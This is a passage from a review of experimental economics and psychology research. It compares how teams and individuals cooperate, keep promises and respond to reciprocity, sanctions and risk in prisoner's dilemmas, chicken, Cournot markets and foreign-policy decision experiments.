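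The change was mostly permanent. Of the 32 teams that began with a plan to defect throughout, 20 had a cooperative plan by their last match. Only 3 of the 26 teams that began with a cooperative plan ended up defecting throughout. Ten teams planned to defect in every match they played.

Teams became no more cooperative than pooling their members' ideas would predict. Cooper and Kagel used a benchmark called "truth wins", which follows the same logic as the previous section's formula for groups. It assumes that a team finds the better choice whenever at least one member would have found it alone. Here the better choice was to open with cooperation, because players who did so earned more on average. The two-person teams started well below the benchmark. By the end they had overtaken the average individual but had reached only the lower edge of the benchmark's margin of error.

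### A partner who cannot speak

Someone who decides for two people might be more cautious or think harder, even without a discussion. To test this, Cooper and Kagel ran four sessions with "silent partners", pairs in which one member decided alone while the other watched the results and earned the same amount.

In the matching sessions, mutual cooperation in the first round of a match rose from 16% in the first match to 68% in the last among teams, from 26% to 44% among individuals, and from 25% to 56% among silent partners. No difference between silent partners and individuals was statistically significant in the regressions, and Cooper and Kagel attribute most of the team effect to communication and joint decisions.

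The first-match figures support them, since responsibility for a partner's earnings did not make deciders more likely to defect at the start. The last-match figures are less clear, because the silent-partner rate lies exactly halfway between the other two. With only four sessions, the experiment cannot rule out that having a partner contributes something to later cooperation. The treatment also cannot separate the effect of talking from that of deciding jointly, since two people can hardly decide jointly without talking.

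Silent partners differed more clearly from teams in how often the outcome of a round, such as mutual cooperation or mutual defection, changed during a match. It changed 1.89 times per match with silent partners, 1.29 times among individuals and 0.87 times among teams, so having a partner was not enough to make play as steady as it was among teams.

### Why teams stay on course

When a team and its opponent had both been cooperating or both been defecting, and the team discussed only the case for changing, it changed 54% of the time. When it also discussed the case for continuing, it changed only 13% of the time, whether the two sides had been cooperating or defecting.

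The decision rule is part of the explanation. Both members of a team had to agree to a change, so one doubtful member could block it. Cooper and Kagel also mention "pluralistic ignorance", in which people who privately reject a practice go along with it because they think everyone else accepts it. Something similar may have happened in the 2015 accountability experiment, where women overestimated how many of their teammates would defect.

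The result differs from Morgan and Tindale's finding that a lone advocate of defection prevailed about half the time against two members who preferred cooperation. Their groups had to choose a course of action, while the teams here often already had one. An argument that persuades a group to defect at the start may therefore be much less effective once the group has settled into cooperation.

Teams may also be steadier because they make fewer mistakes. Cooper and Kagel estimated that in later matches, individuals departed from the strategy they seemed to be following 5.5% of the time, and teams 2.9%. A second person can catch a careless choice or talk a teammate out of an impulse. Cooper and Kagel also cite work by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, who found that individuals with higher cognitive ability were less likely to abandon mutual cooperation. Steadiness may thus reflect good reasoning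 as well as inertia, but good reasoning does not explain why teams were slower to leave mutual defection.

Teams were less likely than individuals to move out of mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. After a round of mutual cooperation, the outcome changed in the next round 2.5% of the time among teams and 3.9% among individuals. After mutual defection, it changed 1.7% of the time among teams and 5.0% among individuals. If these chances stayed constant over nine more rounds, mutual cooperation would break down at least once in about 20% of matches between teams and 30% between individuals. Mutual defection would end at least once in about 14% of matches between teams and 37% between individuals.

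Teams maintained cooperation especially well in the early rounds. When both sides cooperated in the first round, the outcome had changed by the third round for 1.4% of team pairs, compared with 16.0% of individual pairs. But when both sides defected in the first round, the outcome also changed less often between teams, an average of 0.44 times in the whole match compared with 1.48 times between individuals.

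Teams also changed their opening move from one match to the next less often than individuals did. After opening one match with defection, teams opened the next with cooperation 19% of the time and individuals 25% of the time. After opening with cooperation, teams switched to defection 9% of the time and individuals 20%. If these rates continued indefinitely, about 68% of teams and 56% of individuals would open with cooperation.

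The claim that teams learn faster needs qualifying, because individuals who had defected were somewhat more likely than teams to try cooperation in the next match. They were also much more likely to give it up again. Much of the teams' advantage came from keeping what they had learned. Some of the individuals' changes were probably careless choices or brief experiments, so counting the changes does not show how many individuals had understood why cooperation was worthwhile.

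### When actions can go wrong

In the experiments described so far in this section, each side could see exactly what the other had chosen. The teams' improvised plans might work less well if a choice to cooperate sometimes turned into a defection by accident. If each side has a 5% chance of such an accident in each round, two sides that always intend to cooperate have only a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without one. Under grim trigger, a single accident ends cooperation for the rest of the match, so players who want to keep cooperating have to be more forgiving.

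Cason and Mui (2019), in *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies*, studied a game of this kind, in which random events could turn an intended choice into its opposite. Groups of three could discuss which strategy to select from a long list. Groups chose forgiving strategies and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous choice, more often than individuals did. But always defecting was the most popular strategy for both, and they cooperated at similar rates. Neither groups nor individuals experimented much in later matches.

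Experience therefore does not always make groups more cooperative than individuals. A more forgiving strategy preserves cooperation only against an opponent who is willing to cooperate, and many of the opponents here planned to defect throughout. Cason and Mui's groups may also have behaved differently because they chose a complete strategy in advance, while Cooper and Kagel's teams could change their minds after every round.

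Cason and Mui also ran a version without errors, in which both groups and individuals cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. As Cooper and Kagel point out, the payoffs made cooperation so attractive that groups and individuals had little room to differ. Cooperating first was worthwhile if a player saw at least about a 5% chance that the opponent would cooperate, compared with 26% in Cooper and Kagel's game.

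The results with errors conflict with those of Reinders Folmer and colleagues, whose team representatives coped worse than individuals when a computer shrank some of the gifts. Overall, errors significantly reduced giving by representatives but not by individuals, though the difference between their reactions fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). In that experiment, every error made a player look less generous, while an error in Cason and Mui's game could also turn an intended defection into cooperation. The representatives also decided alone, so no teammate could suggest that a disappointing gift might be an accident.

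Even without new opponents, those representatives seem to have adjusted when they could see each other's choices clearly. They gave slightly less than individuals in the first round (p = 0.052), but this gap later disappeared in the version without errors. The computer's reciprocal strategy probably helped because it rewarded generosity in the next round.

Their data contain another sign that experience matters. After the first round, participants who had taken part in similar studies before gave an average of 6.48 coins, compared with 5.15 for newcomers. This difference is larger than the one between representatives and individuals, even in the version with errors. But prior experience was not assigned, and students who keep returning for experiments may simply be more cooperative. The researchers used experience only as a statistical control and did not report whether it narrowed the gap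 between representatives and individuals.

Some effects of rivalry may grow with practice. In *Unity Through Rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen had pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other, either in isolation or in a tournament against another pair. The tournament had no prize, yet it made partners cooperate more with each other, and the effect grew stronger as they gained experience. Partners played each other rather than deciding jointly, so the experiment cannot show how experienced teams treat a rival. It does suggest that people do not quickly lose interest in a contest because it has no prize.

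### Where psychologists and economists still differ

The psychologists' and economists' findings are compatible. Groups of strangers often cooperate less than individuals in their first match, partly out of distrust. With practice, two-person teams can come to cooperate more than individuals, at least when each side can see the other's choices and cooperation is profitable over time. Cooper and Kagel attribute the early gap mainly to teams' greater sensitivity to the risk that the other side would defect, and the later reversal to teams learning faster how to build cooperation.

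However, this does not show that groups in the standard experiment would have overtaken individuals over more matches. In the 1990 version, individuals cooperated in 95% of rounds, which left groups almost no room to do better. Individuals in the economists' experiments cooperated much less, probably in part because they could not talk to their opponents. When Kagel allowed such talk, both teams and individuals almost always opened by cooperating. Teams may therefore overtake individuals mainly where individuals cannot easily arrange to cooperate.

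Contact within groups also differed. Three people sitting in a room can hear each other's tone and know who proposed what, and they may meet again on campus. Teammates in Cooper and Kagel's experiment typed messages and were told not to identify themselves. They still had to reach agreement, but a member who argued for generosity risked little disapproval outside the chat. If the loyalty norm depends on being face to face with teammates, anonymous chat could weaken it and make cooperation easier to propose.

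Group size is another difference, though perhaps a less important one, since McGlynn and Harding found that pairs competed about as much as larger groups when they faced an individual. But two people who disagree are always evenly divided, while in a group of three, two can form a majority and put pressure on the third. Groups that decide by majority vote might therefore be less inclined to keep the status quo. Cason and Mui's groups had three members, but their experiment also differed from Cooper and Kagel's in its payoffs, its errors and the way players chose strategies, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of size.

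New opponents are the hardest difference to interpret, because a team that plays many matches gets both practice and a series of fresh starts. Teams also learned from their opponents. Of the teams that switched to opening with cooperation, two-thirds had just faced an opponent that opened that way, and one-third had faced one in the match before that. Since teams played only other teams, each team that became cooperative made it easier for the next to follow. A small initial difference in how teams learned could have grown as it spread through a session, which is a good reason to treat sessions rather than teams as independent observations.

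An experiment with a different game suggests that teams do not always need new opponents. In *Power of Joint Decision-Making in a Finitely-Repeated Dilemma*, Kamei had two sides decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits both, though each is tempted to let the other contribute. Among players who kept the same opponent throughout, pairs sustained high contributions while individuals contributed steadily less. Teams can therefore do better than individuals after practice with only one opponent, provided the two sides have not already settled into mutual defection, which Cooper and Kagel's teams found hard to leave.

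## Whether talk, reciprocity and threats narrow the difference

If groups defect because they distrust each other or want to win, promises, rewards and threats should be able to restrain them. The evidence on the simplest remedy, letting the two sides talk, is contradictory. In their 2003 review, Wildschut and colleagues found a wider gap between groups and individuals when opponents could talk freely. But when Kagel let opponents talk freely in prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, two-person teams and individuals both cooperated in 95% to 100% of first rounds, leaving almost no gap between them in those rounds.

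### Why talk helps individuals

Talking may increase cooperation more among individuals than among groups. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1993) tested this in *The Role of Communication in Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, using the game in which players can cooperate, defect or withdraw. They expected this difference because groups would find each other's promises harder to believe. They also expected that without talk, individuals would withdraw more often than groups, since a lone player has no teammates to support a selfish choice. The results confirmed both predictions.

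Individuals therefore seem to become cautious when they cannot talk, and talking gives many of them the assurance they need to cooperate. Insko and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why individuals cooperate more in their studies than in most other research on the prisoner's dilemma, where opponents usually cannot talk.

Conversation has to be about the task to increase cooperation. In the first of two experiments reported in *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations*, individuals cooperated more after talking about the task, but not after talking about something else. In the second, sending a message about the task and receiving a cooperative one both increased cooperation. The researchers traced the increase to norms of fairness and trust between individuals. Group members may feel bound by these norms too, but the norm of loyalty to their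 group can lead them to compete instead.

None of this explains Kagel's result. When Kagel and McGee's participants played without talking to their opponents, 41% of teams and 62% of individuals cooperated at the start of the first match. If Kagel's participants would have started at rates similar to these without talking, then talk increased cooperation more among teams than among individuals.

### Whether groups keep their promises

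Groups may also break their word more readily than individuals. Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, using a game in which the first mover either takes a safe $5 or trusts the second mover. A trusted second mover can defect, earning $14 and leaving the first mover with nothing, or cooperate and earn $10. Cooperation usually gives the first mover $12 but sometimes nothing, for an average of $10, so a first mover who gets nothing cannot be sure that the second mover defected.

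Participants played five times, each time with a new opponent, and learned the results only at the end. Nobody could retaliate or build a reputation. In some sessions, the second mover could send one message before the first mover decided:

| | Individuals | Two-person teams |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover trusted, without / with messages** | 50% / 64% | 30% / 53% |
| **Second mover cooperated, without / with messages** | 26% / 45% | 21% / 26% |
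| **Second mover clearly promised to cooperate** | 57% | 56% |
| **Second mover kept a clear promise** | 60% | 27% |

Teams promised as often as individuals but kept their promises less than half as often. Even so, compared with sessions without messages, a clear promise raised first movers' trust by about 28 percentage points among teams and 24 among individuals. Individuals who trusted a promise earned $6.00 on average, more than the safe $5, but teams that did so earned only $2.70. These teams therefore trusted promises too much, whereas Insko and colleagues had expected groups to trust them too little.

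Some teams planned their deception. Among teams that defected, 54% had decided to do so before they settled on their first message, and 36% of those teams went on to promise cooperation. In one team, a member asked whether defecting made them a bad person, and the other replied that it was "worth the guilt".

Team members might have broken promises out of loyalty, since defecting also earns more for a teammate. To test this, Nielsen and colleagues ran sessions in which one member decided alone and a silent partner received the same payoff. These deciders cooperated 61% of the time, or 65% if the pair had first solved a word puzzle together, compared with 45% for individuals and 26% for teams that talked. Team members probably broke promises because they talked with a partner who approved, and evidently not because they cared about the partner's earnings.

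The researchers suggest that deciders wanted to look honest to their silent partners, who could work out the choice from the payoff. In the 2015 accountability experiment, by contrast, women defected more when their teammates would learn their choice. Perhaps people expect teammates to disapprove of a broken promise more than of an ordinary defection. The silent-partner result comes from only five sessions. These were held more than two years after the others, but new sessions with individuals gave much the same results as the old ones.

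Groups are less trustworthy than individuals in some settings, but not all. Nielsen and colleagues cite two trust games played without messages. In these games, the first mover sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second mover chooses how much to return. Kugler and colleagues found that three-person teams returned the same share as individuals, while Song found that group representatives returned a smaller share.

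### Promises in repeated matches

Breaking a promise is less profitable when the two sides will keep playing. With the payoffs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 credits, a side that breaks its promise to cooperate in a single round earns 80 credits instead of 60 if its opponent cooperates. If it defects in the first of ten rounds and its opponent defects from then on, it earns at most 80 + 9 × 40 = 440 credits, when it could have earned 600 by keeping its word. That may be why talk worked for Kagel's teams but not for those of Nielsen and colleagues.

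Kagel's participants hardly needed threats. In their messages, they mostly discussed how much more both sides could earn by cooperating and said little about punishment. When one side defected early, it usually had to compensate the other before cooperation resumed. With the payoffs above, it could do this by cooperating for one round while the other side defected. Each side would then have earned 100 credits over the two rounds, 20 fewer than under steady cooperation.

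Repetition alone does not resolve the conflict, however, because groups in the 1990 experiment also played ten rounds with talk before each one and still defected about half the time. Their representatives could talk only briefly and then had to persuade two group members who had heard none of the conversation. A member of a two-person team has only one other person to persuade, and opponents who can talk without restriction have time to explain why cooperation is worthwhile.

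Experience may also matter, since groups in the standard experiment faced only one opponent. Kagel's figure also covers only first rounds, when breaking a promise puts the most future earnings at risk, while the psychologists' rates are averages over all rounds. The evidence so far suggests that talk makes groups as cooperative as individuals when it reaches everyone who decides and breaking a promise has consequences.

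### Opponents who reciprocate

An opponent can also punish defection without saying anything. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1998) report two experiments on this in *Long-term outcome maximization and the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*. In the first, some participants faced people working for the experimenters who played tit-for-tat, others faced people working for the experimenters who played a strategy called Pavlov, and the rest faced ordinary opponents. The gap between groups and individuals was smaller against tit-for-tat than in the other two conditions.

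Pavlov repeats its last choice if the other side has just cooperated and switches if the other side has just defected. Suppose it begins by cooperating and meets a side that always defects. The defector earns 80 credits in the first round. Pavlov then switches to defection, so both earn 40, and then switches back to cooperation. The defector's earnings keep alternating between 80 and 40, an average of 60, which is what steady cooperation would earn.

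Against Pavlov, a side that cared only about its own credits would have no reason to prefer cooperation or defection. A side that wanted to win would defect, because Pavlov averages only 30 credits against constant defection. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection serves neither aim. It earns an average of 44 credits over ten rounds and puts the defector ahead only in the first. The experiment therefore suggests that responding to defection is not enough unless the response makes exploitation unprofitable.

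In the second experiment, the gap was smaller when the two sides chose one after the other instead of at the same time. The side that chooses second already knows the first side's choice, so it has nothing to fear in that round, but greed remains because it can still earn 80 instead of 60 by exploiting a cooperator. Defection becomes less attractive to the side that chooses first because the other side can respond immediately.

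Insko and colleagues attribute both results to greater concern with long-term earnings. As evidence, they found that groups competed less when their members scored higher on a questionnaire about how much they consider future consequences. This is a correlation, so other differences between far-sighted people and others may explain it.

Reciprocity works less well when actions can go wrong. In an experiment by Reinders Folmer and colleagues, participants played against a tit-for-tat program, and in one version an error shrank one side's gift by three coins every fourth round. Suppose both sides normally give six coins and an error reduces one of the program's gifts to three. If the participant copies it and gives three in the next round, the program gives three in the round after, and the shortfall passes back and forth for the rest of the match. The participant can end the cycle immediately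 by giving six again.

Representatives were less willing than individuals to be this forgiving. When errors were possible, participants gave less if they thought the opponent cared little about equal earnings, and representatives were more likely to think so. Without errors, these impressions did not significantly predict how much people gave. Reinders Folmer and colleagues recommend returning somewhat more than one receives. They also suggest that groups give their representatives enough freedom to do this without being punished for it.

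### Expecting to meet again

A group that expects to deal with its opponent again could compete less even before the opponent has had a chance to reciprocate. Insko and Schopler tested this in *Interindividual–intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction*. Groups competed less when they expected to deal with the same opponents again, but this expectation did not change how much individuals competed. If these individuals already cooperated as readily as those in earlier experiments, they had little room to become more cooperative.

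The effect appeared only in groups that trusted their opponents and whose members scored high on "abstractness", a liking for ideas and possibilities that the researchers measured with two personality questionnaires. This fits the theory, because the prospect of future rounds makes cooperation worthwhile only for a side that thinks ahead and sees a reasonable chance that the other side will cooperate. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of another round, the chance of the other side cooperating had to be above 26%.

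But a result that depends on two other characteristics can easily appear by chance in a small experiment. The result also implies that the prospect of future dealings helps least between groups that already distrust each other, which need it most.

### The threat of mutual ruin

Wolf and colleagues compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, and with two coordination games. In one of these, "battle of the sexes", both sides want to make matching plans but disagree about which plan is better. In the other, "leader", both sides do better if one goes first, and each would rather be the one to go first, like two drivers waiting at a junction.

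Groups competed significantly more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In the coordination games, both groups and individuals took turns getting their preferred outcome, even though participants still saw themselves and their opponents as two groups. Seeing the other side as a rival group is therefore not enough to cause conflict. The chicken result also shows that the discontinuity effect can appear in a game where defecting is not always the better choice.

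The wish to win, or at least not to lose, explains groups' greater competition in chicken better than fear does. A side that expects its opponent to defect protects itself by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken it does better by giving way. If groups simply distrusted each other more than individuals do, they should have cooperated more in chicken. But a side that gives way to a defector finishes behind it, which a side trying not to lose would avoid.

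In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues used two versions of the game of chicken that differed in the payoff for mutual defection. When that payoff was very low, the gap between groups and individuals disappeared. They compared this to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that two nuclear powers will not attack each other if each could destroy the other in return.

To see how the threat works, suppose each side earns 60 credits if both cooperate, and if only one defects, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. If both earn 10 when both defect, a side earns more on average by defecting when it sees more than a one in three chance that the other will cooperate. If each side instead loses 60 credits when both defect, that chance has to be above four in five.

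The harsher version also raises the cost of refusing to give way to an opponent that defects. In both versions, refusing keeps a side from finishing 60 credits behind, but it costs 10 credits in the milder version and 80 in the harsher one. The groups' behaviour suggests that they would give up a few credits to avoid losing, but not many.

The threat worked in a laboratory game where both sides could see the payoffs and the worst outcome was a poor result. Such an experiment shows how people respond to a clear and certain danger, but not how often deterrence fails. In a conflict where mutual defection means real destruction, even a rare failure could outweigh many years of restraint.

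### Punishment that teams choose

Unlike mutual defection, which hurts both sides, a sanction can hurt only the side that defects. In *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, Kamei and Tabero (2021) studied sanctions in a common-fund game with a fixed number of rounds. Each player was either an individual or a team, and each was tempted to let the others contribute.

If each dollar put into the fund returns 40 cents to every player, a player gains 60 cents by keeping a dollar. Only a fine of more than 60 cents for each dollar withheld then makes contributing the better choice. When players could vote on a formal scheme of fines, teams voted much more often than individuals for fines large enough to deter withholding.

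In another version, players could pay to punish each other directly. Teams punished low contributors more often than individuals did, so they misdirected a smaller share of their punishment. Teams also sustained cooperation better than individuals, which Kamei and Tabero attribute to the teams' more effective punishment.

This supports the view that teams understand incentives better. A team that votes for a deterrent fine is also subject to it, so it gives up the chance to exploit the others in return for protection from them. But the players belonged to one community with a common fund, and they could outvote or punish a free rider. Two rivals cannot outvote each other, and a side that is punished may see it as an attack.

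### Uncertain losses

The remedies so far change what an opponent can say or do. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, changed only whether the losses were certain. Their game models risks that two parties share. An airline that screens its luggage carefully, for instance, can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline. Each side decides whether to pay 45 units for protection, which also makes the other side safer:

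| A's choice | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | A loses 45 | A loses 145 with a 20% chance, otherwise 45 (average 65) |
| **Do not invest** | A loses 100 with a 40% chance, otherwise nothing (average 40) | A loses 100 with a 52% chance, otherwise nothing (average 52) |

In the other version, players simply lost the average amounts. Both versions are prisoner's dilemmas on average. A side that does not invest saves 5 units if the other side invests and 13 if the other side does not, yet both sides lose less if both invest than if neither does. The 202 participants played ten-round matches as individuals or in groups of three, with a new opponent for each match.

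When losses were certain, groups cooperated in 32% of rounds and individuals in 78%. When losses were uncertain, groups cooperated in 52% of rounds and individuals in 22%. Most of this reversal came from individuals, whose cooperation fell by 56 percentage points, while cooperation among groups rose by 20.

Pooled insight explains part of the result when losses were certain. Individuals defected 22% of the time, so the earlier formula, in which one member who sees the case for defecting persuades the rest, predicts that groups would defect 53% of the time. They defected 68% of the time. When losses were uncertain, the formula predicts 99%, but groups defected 48% of the time, so something else must have restrained them.

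In recorded discussions, 13 of 14 groups facing certain losses accepted every suggestion to defect for higher profits. When losses were uncertain, 11 of 30 groups rejected such a suggestion at least once, and 59% of the rejections were about risk. In 50% of groups with certain losses, at least one member recognised that defecting was the better choice on average, compared with 17% of groups with uncertain losses. Groups voiced fear of being exploited about equally often in both versions.

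Gong and colleagues suggest that members hesitated to propose a gamble that the others might later blame them for. They also suggest that members feel more pressure to be decent to the other side when no one can easily show that defection is best for the group. They acknowledge that their data cannot confirm either idea.

The first idea has an important limit. Investing was both the cooperative choice and the cautious one, but in other conflicts cooperating is riskier. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness and Jackson in which a player could take a safe payoff of 8 or try to cooperate, which paid 9 if the other player did the same and 1 otherwise. About a third of participants chose differently when a silent partner's earnings were also at stake, and 90% of these took less risk on the partner's behalf, which meant cooperating less.

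The samples were also small, with only 16 groups and 22 individuals facing certain losses. Players influenced each other's choices during a match, and the statistical analysis did not fully account for this. The reversal is large enough to be credible, but its exact size is uncertain. The results for groups facing certain losses also cast doubt on the benefits of experience, since these groups played at least five matches and still cooperated far less than individuals overall.

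Gong and colleagues propose that a mediator or regulator could encourage cooperation by stressing how uncertain the outcomes are. That might work where defection exposes a side to a large loss. But uncertainty about whether the other side meant to cooperate discouraged cooperation among the representatives studied by Reinders Folmer and colleagues. A mediator would therefore have to stress the shared danger without casting doubt on the opponent's intentions.

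### Which motive each remedy acts on

A remedy for fear has to make cooperation safer, and a remedy for greed has to make exploitation less rewarding. Reassurance alone probably does little about greed, as the 2005 experiment on trust by Insko and colleagues suggested. The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Effect on fear | Effect on greed | Evidence that it narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
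| **Talk between opponents** | Reassures a side that believes the promises | Little, unless a broken promise has a cost | Conflicting; depends on the setting |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Shows that cooperation is safe, if there are no errors | Makes exploitation unprofitable | Strongest: direct experiments and the 2003 review |
| **Choosing in turn** | Removes it for the second side | Remains for the second side | One experiment |
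| **Expected future dealings** | Little; they help only if trust exists | Gives a reason to forgo quick gains | Weak: one experiment, and only some groups responded |
| **Mutual ruin** | Turns it into a reason to give way | Makes the wish to win expensive | One experiment with low stakes |
| **Sanctions** | Makes others' cooperation more likely | Removes the profit from defecting | Promising, but from a common fund rather than a contest between two sides |
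| **Uncertain losses** | No clear change | Makes defection a gamble | One experiment with a large effect, where cooperation was the safer choice |

Tit-for-tat has the best support, partly because it acts on both fear and greed. For the same reason, its success cannot show which motive matters more. The game of Chicken separates them better because fear favors cooperating and greed favors defecting, and its results suggest that greed matters more. For groups that mainly want to win, a credible penalty for defecting is likely to reduce competition more than reassurance would.

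## Whether the finding carries over to governments and firms

People report a similar difference between groups and individuals in their own lives. Pemberton, Insko and Schopler studied this in four ways in *Memory for and experience of differential competitive behavior of individuals and groups* (1996). Participants in the first study recalled past dealings and rated those between groups as more competitive than those between individuals. In the second, competitive dealings made up a larger share of the group dealings participants recalled than of the individual ones.

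The other two studies used diaries, which made them less reliant on memory, since people may remember clashes between groups better. In the third, participants recorded their dealings for seven days and again rated those between groups as more competitive. In the fourth, they recorded how many dealings were cooperative and how many were competitive, and the balance was more cooperative with individuals than with groups.

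The diaries make it unlikely that payoff tables alone produce the effect. Unlike experiments, however, they do not hold the situation constant. People choose many of the individuals they spend time with, while they often meet another group because of a match or a dispute. Suppose someone behaves competitively in 60% of contests and 10% of other dealings, whether the other side is an individual or a group. If contests make up a tenth of this person's dealings with individuals and half of those with groups, the diary will show competition in 15% of dealings with individuals and 35% of those with groups. Participants also judged their own encounters, and those who expected groups to be hostile may have seen more hostility.

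### How governments and firms differ from laboratory groups

Like the most competitive laboratory groups, cabinets and boards decide jointly, and colleagues can see what each member supports but outsiders can't. Their members also answer to voters, shareholders or a party, and negotiators who answer to constituents tend to bargain harder.

Unlike governments and firms, laboratory groups usually consist of strangers who play for small sums and then part. They have no staff, no courts to turn to and no history with their opponents. Some of these differences would make governments and firms compete more than laboratory groups do, and others would make them compete less.

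A minister who will need colleagues' support next month has more reason to please them than a student has to please a group they will never see again. Long membership could therefore strengthen the loyalty norm. But it could also make dissent safer, because a member with a record of loyalty can argue for a concession without seeming disloyal.

When the stakes are larger, each side can lose more by competing just to win. Wolf and colleagues found that groups playing a game of chicken were no more competitive than individuals when mutual defection led to very large losses. But larger stakes also give each side more reason to fear misplacing its trust. Schopler and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs in 1991, but laboratory payoffs are far smaller than the losses from a war or a bankruptcy.

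An organization's staff can work out the consequences of a choice and remember how an opponent behaved years ago, which should make the value of lasting cooperation easier to see. But staff can also have aims of their own. The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, that large organizations and political actors both shape a government's policy, and that treating the government as one calculating person hides this.

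Courts can change the payoffs by enforcing contracts. With payoffs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 credits, a side gains 20 by defecting. If both sides sign a contract that fines a defector 25 credits, defecting against a cooperator earns 55, while cooperating earns 60. Against a defector, defecting earns 15 and cooperating earns 20. Cooperating is then the better choice for both groups and individuals. Firms can often sign such contracts, but states in a serious dispute seldom have a court that can enforce one.

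Power is also rarely equal outside the laboratory. Wildschut and Insko cite an analysis of speeches to the United Nations General Assembly in which Israeli and Palestinian representatives both spoke of threats to their security and their desire for peace. The Palestinians, who had less power, did so more often. This suggests that the fear a side expresses depends partly on how much power it has, an influence that a comparison between groups and individuals with equal power doesn't capture.

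The discontinuity effect is hard to apply to governments and large firms because it is a difference between groups and individuals, and these organizations have no individual counterpart. Even a dictator or a founder with full control acts for an organization and deals with other organizations. The practical question is usually whether one person or several should decide for the organization. The standard experiment does not answer this because it changes who decides, whom the decision affects and whom the decider faces all at once.

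### Firms choosing how much to produce

Economists often study competition between firms with the Cournot duopoly, a model in which two firms decide at the same time how much to produce. The more they produce together, the lower the price. Suppose the price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. The profits at two levels of output are then:

| | B produces 30 | B produces 40 |
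|---|---|---|
| **A produces 30** | A earns 1,800, B earns 1,800 | A earns 1,500, B earns 2,000 |
| **A produces 40** | A earns 2,000, B earns 1,500 | A earns 1,600, B earns 1,600 |

If each firm can produce only 30 or 40, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms collude by producing 30 each, which maximizes their joint profit. If each produces 40, neither can earn more by changing its output alone, which economists call the Cournot outcome. Cooperation between the firms harms their customers, so a group that fails to cooperate here may benefit the public.

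Waichman and von Blanckenburg (2020), in *Is there no "I" in "Team"?*, compared individuals and teams in this kind of market. Their first experiment, with 216 participants, found no difference, with both individuals and teams producing about the Cournot amount.

In the second experiment, with 198 participants, the researchers recommended the collusive output. Individuals then produced less and colluded more than teams. This difference persisted in the second half of the experiment and did not depend on whether teammates talked to each other or sat together.

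The gap between teams and individuals appeared when something made individuals more cooperative. In the 1990 experiment, for example, talk between opponents reduced individuals' defection to 5%. When individuals already compete, teams can't compete much more than they do.

It is less clear why teams resisted the recommendation. Discussion was not the cause, so the advantage that Cooper and Kagel attribute to talking things through cannot explain it. Teams may have resisted because each member was deciding on behalf of a teammate, although partners who did not talk to each other in Cooper and Kagel's experiment played much like individuals. Participants may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. If individuals were more eager to oblige than teams, the second experiment by Waichman and von Blanckenburg partly measured obedience to the experimenters.

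The first experiment is the better guide to ordinary product markets, since competition law in most countries forbids organizing collusion. That experiment gives no reason to expect a firm run by a committee to price more aggressively than one run by its owner. The second experiment is closer to cases where someone proposes lawful cooperation between firms, such as setting a shared technical standard.

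Teams may still compete more skilfully. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, summarize two earlier experiments by Cooper and Kagel on limit pricing, in which an established firm sets its price to keep a rival out of the market. Two-person teams understood their opponents' incentives better than individuals did. They also applied what they had learned to a version with different payoffs, which individuals in the first experiment failed to do. In such a game, understanding the opponent better makes a firm a tougher competitor.

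### Foreign-policy choices

Psychologists have identified several habits of thought that could make leaders too ready for conflict, and Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon called them "hawkish biases". Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues tested in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) whether groups correct them. They ran three large experiments, which covered three biases:

- Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.
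- The intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that someone who caused harm meant to.
- Risk seeking in the domain of losses is the tendency to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Someone with this tendency would rather take an even chance of losing 100 soldiers or none than accept the certain loss of 50, though the average loss is the same.

Groups were as susceptible as individuals to all three biases. Neither groups with a leader nor groups of equals had significantly less bias. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

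In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". Joshua Kertzer, another of the researchers, applied the third bias to the invasion of Ukraine. He thought Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than Putin expected, and that deliberating with others was unlikely to prevent this.

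These experiments bear more directly than the prisoner's dilemma on whether one person or several should decide, because in foreign policy the adversary is another country and the choice affects a whole population, whoever decides. If deciding together made people more suspicious, groups should have shown more reactive devaluation and a stronger intentionality bias than individuals. They showed about the same amount of both, so part of the discontinuity effect may come from acting for a group and facing another group, which a lone leader also does.

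The result on risk from Kertzer and colleagues conflicts with the experiment by Gong and colleagues, in which groups facing uncertain losses gambled less often than individuals. Kertzer and colleagues had much larger samples and used foreign policy problems. But Gong and colleagues' groups played several matches against an opponent, so their members had time to see a gamble go wrong. Groups may become more careful than individuals only after seeing a gamble fail, though neither experiment tested this.

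Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that foreign-policy groups usually mix leaders and advisers with different amounts of experience, and that this mix can have psychological benefits or drawbacks. An inexperienced president may defer to veteran advisers, while an experienced one may ignore them. Studies that treat group members as equals cannot detect either pattern.

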